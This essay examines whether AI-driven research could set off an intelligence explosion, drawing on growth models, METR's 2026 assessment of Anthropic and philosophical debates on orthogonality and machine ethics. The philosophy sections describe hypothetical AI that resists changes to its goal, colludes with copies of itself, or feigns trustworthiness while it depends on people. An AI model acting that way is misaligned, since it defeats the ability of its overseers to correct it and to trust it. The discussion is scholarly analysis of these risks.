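Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has raised computer players' ratings roughly linearly. But how modest the gains look depends on the scale. A player who gains 400 rating points becomes ten times as likely to win as to lose against a former equal (ignoring draws), so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The intelligence explosion depends on how much more research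 a better AI can do, which neither ratings nor odds measure.

Two further objections are that chips can't shrink forever and that a process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. Few defenders of an intelligence explosion deny that it would end somewhere. These objections count against superintelligence only if the limit is close to human level. They count against a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if the limit takes effect within the next few rounds of improvement, because that forecast doesn't require growth to accelerate for decades.

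### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard model for the race between research effort and difficulty. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let L be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the software's efficiency halves the rate at which the same effort improves it.

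Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
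|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 30 years |

When λ is greater than β, progress speeds up. If each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, an infinite series of doublings would fit into less than eight years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Real software would reach some limit before then. When λ is smaller than β, AI keeps improving but more and more slowly, even though humans aren't slowing it down.

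Forecasters therefore care most about whether the ratio λ/β is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that when growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They collected the available estimates of both. Several research teams have estimated that software becomes 2.5 to 3.5 times as efficient each year, though one recent estimate is 10 times. For research effort, AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

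If software efficiency triples in a year in which research effort grows 2.5-fold, the ratio is

log 3 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 1.2

and progress would speed up. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold while effort grows as fast as the chip supply, the ratio is about 0.8 and progress would slow down. With the highest estimate for software and the lowest for staff, it comes to more than 3. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who study the effects of advanced AI at the research group Forethought, used a similarly wide range in 2025, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. Their middle value favours an explosion, but nobody could rule one in or out with figures this uncertain.

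### Computing power, experiments and other limits

The model assumes that research effort consists only of thinking. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If AI supplied a million new researchers and the company bought no new chips, all the researchers would have to share the same computing power for their experiments.

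Suppose, for illustration, that research progress depends equally on labour and experiments, so that doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only the square root of two. This halves the exponent on AI labour, so a λ of 1.2 is effectively 0.6. If β is 1, each doubling then takes 1.32 times as long as the last, and growth slows instead of accelerating.

But nobody knows how far good ideas can replace experiments, and much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil is about this question. A cleverer researcher might learn as much from ten well-chosen tests as others do from a hundred. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the economists who wrote the paper with Cunningham, tried to use AI companies' spending to measure how easily labour can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

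Some evidence also suggests that better software depends on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If researchers find their best improvements by working at ever larger scales, a company with a fixed number of chips would find fewer such improvements, however good its AI researchers were.

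Progress could also come in a "growth spurt", speeding up for a while and then stalling. Suppose that training a model has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, the whole job needs 55% as much computing power as before, a 1.8-fold improvement. Further work on that part could never more than double the efficiency of the whole job. AI is likely to help most where checking a result takes little computing power, such as in making a finished model run faster. It probably helps less with designing new kinds of models, which take a lot of computing power to test.

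The same difference could exist between AI research and the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, without getting much better at other valuable work. In that case, Lifland and colleagues could be right that there will be a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but wrong that AI will do all white-collar work soon afterwards.

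Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and data centres, but it can continue when the software loop runs short of chips. It is already happening at AI companies, whose revenue pays for part of their computing power.

### How strong the loop is now

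Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the feedback loop directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. They calculated that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been about 9% since AI companies launched coding agents.

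On these numbers the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it would need for a self-sustaining acceleration. The authors call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it depends partly on engineers' judgement of their own productivity. They also see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future. The first version of the paper came out in July 2026 and a later one in September, both before METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Two of the paper's nine authors, including Cunningham, work at METR, so it isn't wholly independent of METR's work.

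### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

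The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. The answer depends considerably on how one does the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
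| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The figure of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast as before. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Tests may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, making its recent progress look faster than it is. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poor guide to the real trend.

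The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside can examine. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the idea that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, which one could still argue from the public models alone. The unreleased models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave when it released its Haiku 5.5 model.

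Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% applies only to the present acceleration, and it thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If we apply the same 80% to the lower figure of 1.4, AI's contribution is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3, which is close to what the more cautious forecasters had expected for 2026.

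The people METR interviewed said that AI helps mainly as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the report in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. So the report describes a company whose researchers work much faster with AI, but whose AI does not yet develop its own successors.

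### What staff say about their own work

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

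METR has good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without. The programmers thought AI had made them faster, but the tasks they did with AI took 19% longer. METR (2026) said in a February update that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that it could no longer measure by how much. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

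The polls' figure of a 12-fold rise in the productivity of Anthropic's staff is probably much too high. If it were right, and AI had sped up the company's progress only 1.7-fold, as METR's figures imply, then something other than staff time would have to be holding progress back. By a simple extrapolation, doubling everyone's productivity again would speed up progress by only about 16%. Anyone who cites the figure of 12 as a sign of an approaching explosion should therefore also accept that there is a severe bottleneck.

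The amount of code that people write looks like a more objective measure. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that each engineer now contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued in July that the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. We can see roughly why from a simple case. If coding is a third of the job and the rest goes no faster, eight times as much code gives

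8^(1/3) = 2

times as much research. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, which is doubtful, since AI tends to write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Redactions and other doubts

METR gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full version was about 100 pages long. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made cuts and which of METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

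McCandlish accepted that the cuts make it harder for others to check the work, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable worry for anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous, but the cuts mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. That judgement wasn't unanimous. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

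METR's past criticism of Anthropic is some reason to trust its independence. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusions (METR, 2026). It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

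Anthropic's statements in August also look cautious in hindsight. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the same document, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little given the uncertainty, but a reader of the public version could have imagined a much lower number.

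The most serious doubts are about what the index measures. It covers well-specified tasks that a computer can check easily, and METR acknowledged that it could exaggerate the real improvement. Another METR study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the recent AI agents' solutions that had passed the automatic tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Naam's objection to time horizons also applies to the index. If progress on companies' real tasks is much slower than progress on tests, doubling the pace on tests could mean a far smaller change in the pace of research.

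METR also mentioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. A change in training methods can also make progress much faster, even if AI isn't speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as earlier ones. But most of METR's comparison period came after the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't easily explain a further speed-up from October 2025.

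### Faster progress and runaway progress

Even if METR is right that AI has nearly doubled the pace, it doesn't follow that the pace will go on rising. The growth model shows why. Let s be the strength of the loop as a fraction of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, so that s is about 0.6 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If the number of people and chips keeps growing at its usual rate, progress eventually settles at

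pace with the loop = pace without it ÷ (1 − s)

A loop with half the required strength would therefore double the pace and then stop speeding it up. The 1.7-fold effect that METR's figures imply would need a strength of only about 0.4. A company could speed up by that much and then continue at the new pace for years.

The formula also gives some support to the other side. The loop takes time to have its full effect, so today's pace may understate how strong it already is. As s approaches 1, small changes in s have large effects. At 0.6 the pace is 2.5 times what it would be without the loop, at 0.8 it is five times, and at 1 it never levels off. Someone who thinks AI's contribution to research is still rising quickly can reasonably expect much faster progress soon, even though the loop is too weak for that today.

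METR found no significant limits in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would slow Anthropic down over the following 12 months, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster progress. It wasn't confident in the finding because its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

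Cunningham and colleagues say that for outsiders to estimate the loop properly, companies would have to publish how fast software efficiency improves, how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic but couldn't publish much of it. On the day METR's assessment came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks. That analysis is supposed to cover how the company stands against its safety policy, which treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

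## Whether greater intelligence would bring an ethics of its own

If AI takes over the design of its successors, it will also influence what they value. Some people find this reassuring because they expect a more intelligent machine to have better moral judgement. Others expect it to pursue whatever goal it already has more effectively. Philosophers have had much the same argument about people since the eighteenth century, when David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about whether reason alone can tell anyone what to want.

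### Ethics as something to find out

Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He meant moral questions with correct answers that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence. Many practical questions are at least partly like this. People who agree that a city should prevent as many deaths as possible can still disagree about whether to spend money on hospitals or safer roads, and a better thinker would be more likely to get that right. But if people disagree about whether a painless death is bad for a cow, there may be no fact for a better thinker to discover.

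Bostrom's argument also concerns moral knowledge rather than behaviour. In the same paper he imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal. Such a machine could know more about ethics than any philosopher and still destroy people's property to make paperclips.

Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers argued that if Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also bring a morality explosion. He saw two weak points in this argument. A machine might be intelligent without being rational, and Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, in which case there is no reason to expect it from intelligence alone. Chalmers leaned tentatively towards Hume's opposing view. He also noted that, even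 if Kant was right, a machine that rejects irrational values might reject some of the values its makers gave it.

According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2015), even if rational agents come to agree about values, this applies only to agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be extremely good at getting results without such goals or plans.

### The orthogonality thesis

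The same philosopher also gave the best-known statement of the opposing view, the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

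Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. An agent can use that skill for any end. A machine that could plan the eradication of malaria could use the same ability to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and it could not learn from the planning itself that one goal was better than the other.

Hume's theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis. He thought that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. On this view, a machine could learn every fact about suffering without wanting to reduce it. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an intelligent machine might still never acquire them, or it might have other desires strong enough to override them. Its mind might also contain nothing like human beliefs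 and desires. Someone who relies on Kant to reject the thesis therefore has to show both that intelligence brings the right beliefs and that those beliefs outweigh any competing desires.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. Bostrom defends the thesis here by defining intelligence narrowly, so the thesis leaves open whether a machine that was wiser in the everyday sense would have better goals.

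Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he doesn't claim that all of them are equally likely or equally easy to build. Developers train AI on human writing and reward it for behaving acceptably, so its goals won't be chosen at random from all possible goals. Showing that a dangerous goal is probable requires further evidence about training. The thesis is much more effective against the view that nobody has to worry about an AI's goals because intelligence will make them good.

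Kurzweil has argued that intelligent machines will easily overcome any barrier people set up. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reply that a machine able to rewrite itself need not want to become hostile. Gandhi wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the killing and doesn't want it to happen. By the same reasoning, a machine would usually protect its final goal, whether that goal was kind or terrible. In some cases it might still adopt a new one, such as keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. The argument works best for a machine with one clearly defined top goal. Bostrom notes that people let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they value, and a trained neural network might be more like a person in this way.

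### Whether a machine would question its goals

Vincent Müller, who ran the 2012 survey of AI experts with Bostrom, later challenged the way people use the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
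2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. The chess program AlphaZero is highly intelligent in this sense, but its abilities are limited to the board and it is not a threat to anyone. A machine would need general intelligence of the human kind to escape human control, and people with general intelligence can ask whether their goals are worth having. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might think about that goal and decide to stop. They therefore consider the argument invalid, though they agree that badly designed AI could do very serious damage.

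Häggström (2021), a mathematician who has made a similar case for danger, replied that the standard argument still holds. In an online discussion of the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a critic used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In suicide chess the aim is to lose, but the rules are otherwise almost the same as in ordinary chess. A player could study the board forever without learning which game she ought to be playing. The critic argued that a machine likewise can't learn what to aim for from facts about the world.

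Müller and Cannon are right that a machine capable of outwitting people could probably think about its goals. But the argument for danger requires only one machine that thinks about a harmful goal and keeps it, as many people have done. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, writes that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. The ability to reconsider a goal isn't enough of a constraint, because the machine also needs a standard for judging the goal.

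Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, suggests how greater intelligence might bring an ethics of its own. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, because it leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that couldn't hold real paper. If a clip counts only when somebody could use it, the machine has a reason to leave some paper and some people. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a machine with a complicated goal will have to learn what the goal is.

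Petersen argues that a machine could correct its final goal by seeking coherence, which means making its beliefs and goals fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. Such a correction otherwise seems impossible, because any deeper standard the machine used would be its real final goal, and a change made without one would be arbitrary. Coherence is too formal to be a goal itself, but it can still rule goals out. For instance, a machine can't coherently want to make paperclips from a material it believes doesn't exist.

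Petersen then returns to Parfit's Tuesdays, using a version by the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and would cancel, so she has to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen argues that she is bad at planning even by Bostrom's standards, because an intelligent agent protects its goals against its own future self. So the line between a foolish goal and a foolish plan is less sharp than Bostrom's reply to Parfit requires.

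Getting from coherence to ethics is much harder. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Petersen thinks that coherence, combined with certain beliefs any superintelligence would have, is enough for ethical behaviour. But an agent can cooperate with its future self and care nothing for anyone else. His argument also applies only to goals too complicated to program, which excludes calculating the digits of pi. He claims only that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows, and his argument gives that claim some support.

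### What people would want on reflection

A machine that keeps its goals forever is a problem even if its makers thought the goals were good. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Random changes to the mind's values wouldn't have helped, since most would have made them worse. Archimedes would have needed a method that led to better ethics than his own, although nobody could tell him where he was wrong. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did something similar when they built a machine that played better than they could, but they knew what counted as winning.

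Yudkowsky proposed such a method in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The machine's makers would have it work out what goals people would want it to have if they knew more and had thought for longer, instead of giving it a moral theory. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent extrapolated volition*, prefers this to programming in any particular theory, but describes parts of it as underspecified. The proposal also responds to the difficulty people have in specifying what they want, which Muehlhauser and Helm emphasise in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*.

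If Archimedes accepted slavery because he had false beliefs about slaves, a machine that worked out what he would want with true beliefs would reject slavery. But if he knew the facts and didn't care, the machine might preserve slavery for as long as it ran. The same problem arises today if people would still disagree after learning everything relevant, because the machine would have no single answer to find.

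Petersen describes a related design in which the machine is unsure which values are right and averages over the possibilities:

value of an action = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₙUₙ

Each U is the score that one set of values gives the action, and each p is the machine's probability that this set is the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is comparing a meal with meat to one without. Values that ignore animals give the meat an advantage of 2 for its taste, while values that count animal suffering give it −10. If p is the probability of the second set, the machine will reject the meat when

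−10p + 2(1 − p) < 0

which is true whenever p is above 1/6. The machine would therefore refuse meat while thinking there was an 80% chance that animals don't matter. This may be sensible caution, but it depends on putting both sets of values on one scale, and it isn't clear what the common unit would be. Nobody knows how to specify the test for which values are right either. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, adds that it is unclear how anyone could tell from a machine's internal structure what it had come to value.

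### Learning ethics by living with others

Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, compares teaching machines morality to being a parent. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, develops a similar idea from research on children. Infants learn to predict the people around them by working out what those people want and believe. By the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule because they think it is unfair or too harmful, and will say so. Adults teach them surprisingly little of this directly. Railton thinks children learn it mostly through general abilities for understanding people, along with curiosity and a readiness to trust others until they prove unreliable.

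Railton also polled his students at the University of Michigan about runaway trolleys. About 80% would divert a trolley onto a track where it would kill one worker instead of five, but about 75% wouldn't push a large man off a bridge to stop it. One common explanation is that people recoil from using physical force, so Railton also asked about beckoning to a distant man so that he steps in front of the trolley. Between 60% and 70% wouldn't do that either. When he asked whether they would trust a roommate who had done these things, most students said that pushing the man would reduce their trust, and they answered similarly about beckoning, but diverting the trolley made no difference to most of them. He suggests that people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive, but they fit his view that moral judgement draws on the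 same understanding of people that we use for everything else.

If Railton is right, a machine could acquire much of this understanding without human feelings. Machines that can make commitments and regulate their own behaviour could also negotiate terms of cooperation with people. He cites corporations as a precedent, since they have no unified consciousness but have their own goals and can keep contracts. He admits that controlling corporations is "still a work in progress".

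Railton argues that ethics and intelligence develop together, so removing one would damage the other. He cites evidence that psychopaths tend to have problems with attention, self-control and foreseeing harm to themselves. Some manipulative people are quite intelligent and do well, but he argues that they exploit communities of trust they could not have built. This is reasonable for humans, who need one another, but a superintelligence might cooperate with copies of itself that share its goal, and then it would have little need for people's trust. Railton says that a machine must give other people's goals weight for their own sake, but being able to predict those goals doesn't make a machine give them weight. Upbringing might, though a machine could also learn to look trustworthy only while it depended on people.

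### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Some philosophers would deny that any of this is ethics. BioEdge's *Can machines be moral?* (2025) summarises an argument by the Australian ethicist Rob Sparrow, who imagines a son deciding whether to keep his dying father alive or let him die so that his organs can save three strangers. The son could ask an app for advice, but he would still be responsible for the decision, and it matters that the man is his father. Sparrow argues that a machine can imitate the son's choice but can't make it as a son, and that for the foreseeable future the idea of a machine feeling remorse will make no sense.

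*Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reviews several objections of this kind. Kenneth Himma argues that a moral decision requires free choice and deliberation. Amanda Sharkey argues that machines don't care about human lives and only decide as if they did. Jaana Hallamaa and Taina Kalliokoski think machines lack the reflective self-control that responsibility requires. Of the ten recent papers in the review, only one openly favoured developing artificial moral agents and two clearly opposed it.

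In *Making Moral Machines*, the favourable paper, Formosa and Ryan define an artificial moral agent by what it does: it takes in information, makes ethical judgements in real time without human help, and acts on them in new situations. A self-driving car could meet this definition, on a very small scale, if it swerved towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because it was programmed to maximise happiness. They leave aside conscious machines with free will, Moor's highest grade, because the debate about them is unresolved.

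Formosa and Ryan reply to the objection that nobody can put ethics into a program by noting that programmers can't write down how to play expert Go either, but AI learned to play it. They also think moral disagreement is no reason to give up, since nearly everyone agrees about some cases, such as killing for fum. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reply to enthusiasts that machines need to be safe, not moral. They also worry that keeping moral agents as servants would be wrong. Formosa and Ryan answer that a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need to be a moral agent, and that the ban on enslaving moral agents is no more a reason not to build them than the ban on enslaving children is a reason not to have children.

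Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "moral". Sparrow could accept that Formosa and Ryan's car works as they describe, and Formosa and Ryan could accept that it feels no remorse. The two sides still disagree about who should take responsibility for it. Sharkey insists that the makers of a machine can't pass their responsibility on to it. Railton's example of corporations suggests that an organisation can have obligations without feelings, but people inside a corporation can feel remorse and go to prison, and a machine might have no such people inside it.

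### A machine that refuses to serve meat

Suppose a city asks a superintelligent machine to plan its school meals, and the machine leaves out meat. It explains that animals suffer on farms and that the children could eat just as well without meat.

If moral truths can be discovered, a superintelligent machine that refuses to order beef may have discovered that eating farmed animals is wrong. People who disagree would be mistaken, as the ancient Greeks were about slavery, and on a Kantian view other superintelligences should come to act on the same conclusion whatever goals they started with. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would expect some of them to understand the reasoning fully and still order beef. On the defender's account, the machine discovered facts about farms and nutrition, but it refused because it already had a goal that gave weight to animal suffering, probably from its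 training.

If a machine built on Yudkowsky's proposal concluded that eating meat was wrong, it would have found that people would give up meat if they knew more. If they wouldn't, its conclusion would be a mistake, however much the animals suffered. Negotiation would do even less for a cow, which has nothing to offer and can't keep an agreement. A machine that had learned to care about harm, as Railton hopes, might object on the cow's behalf, much as a four-year-old resists a cruel rule. Of these machines, Railton's comes closest to making a choice. On Sparrow's view, it would still only have computed an answer, because no decision about a school menu could weigh on its conscience.

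It would be hard to tell these apart by asking several machines. If they had all learned from human writing, that writing would include centuries of arguments for vegetarianism, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they had discovered anything.

The city still has to decide what food to serve. If the council believes the machine can discover moral truths, it has some reason to defer to the machine even when nobody can follow the argument, as patients defer to doctors. It has no such reason if it believes the machine merely computed the answer, but it should still consider the argument, because whether animals suffer on farms doesn't depend on who points it out.

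## When AI might have an ethics of its own

Nobody has a well-founded date for when AI might have an ethics of its own. Researchers do not appear to have published a survey of experts on this question, although they have asked about related events, such as when a machine will be able to feel. The answer also depends on what "an ethics of its own" means. AI systems very probably already have some leanings that nobody chose, but there is no clear case of a machine reaching a moral conclusion that was new to people. Philosophers also disagree about what would make a machine a full moral agent, so they might not agree that one existed even after somebody built it.

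### What ethicists expect

The closest study collected opinions instead of years. Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, invited 277 scholars who had published on the ethics of AI, and 50 of them completed the task. Each participant sorted 45 statements on a grid from −5 (disagree most) to +5 (agree most), which had room for only three statements at each end. The researchers then looked for people who had sorted the statements in similar ways. They found five groups and worked out a typical ranking for each. The study's supplement, *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, gives all the scores, including these:

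| Statement | Machine ethics is the way forward | Safety checks are enough | Machines need human values | Machines cannot moralise | Machines will be superior moral agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will inevitably become full ethical agents | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| Machines capable of ethical reasoning are unavoidable | 5 | −4 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| There is a long way to go before machines can replace human judgement in difficult moral situations | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
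| Machines will be better moral agents than humans | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| Ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm | −4 | 5 | −4 | 5 | −3 |

No group ranked the statement "Machines will inevitably become full ethical agents" above the middle of the grid, not even the group that expects machines to be better moral agents than people. The word "inevitably" is probably part of the reason. One participant commented that full ethical agents could very well arrive, but not inevitably.

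All five groups tended to think there is a long way to go. One participant thought that closing the gap between machines and people would take "many decades of research" and might prove impossible without breakthroughs in machine consciousness. That comment is the closest thing to a date in the study, and it predates ChatGPT by about two years.

The scores can't show how common each view is among ethicists. The method is meant to discover which views exist, and Martinho and colleagues point out that researchers who use it make no claim about what share of the population holds each one. The smallest group is based on three people's answers.

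Even a better survey might not produce an agreed date, as the last row of the table suggests. Two groups put the claim that ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm among the statements they agreed with most, while the other three rejected it. Faster progress in computing gives people who accept the claim no reason to expect a moral agent sooner, so it would change only some ethicists' forecasts.

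### Forecasts of machines that feel

Researchers have collected proper probabilities for a different event, the arrival of AI with subjective experience, which means that there is something it is like to be the machine. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, questioned 67 people in early 2025, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting. They asked about computer systems that have subjective experience and can fare well or badly to at least roughly the degree that a person can. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 and set no such minimum. The table gives the median answers:

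| Chance that AI with subjective experience exists by | Caviola and Saad's experts | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year of the survey | 4.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2034 | not asked | 25% | 30% |
| 2040 | 40% | not asked | not asked |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% | 70% | 60% |

The figures for 2030 and 2050 for the researchers and the public come from respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year. The other figures come from respondents who were given the year.

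All three groups put an even chance at 2050, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People asked for a distant year tend to choose a round one, and respondents who supplied years had no way to answer "never". When Dreksler and colleagues asked about "never" separately, the median researcher gave it a 10% chance and the median member of the public 25%. The medians also hide wide disagreement. Among researchers who gave a probability for 2100, a quarter put it at 30% or less and another quarter at 95% or more.

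Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The seven professional forecasters in the sample gave a median of 15% for 2040, while the specialists in AI research and policy gave 50%. With so few forecasters, the gap may be partly chance. Some participants also lowered their figures to allow for a catastrophe that would stop anyone from building digital minds.

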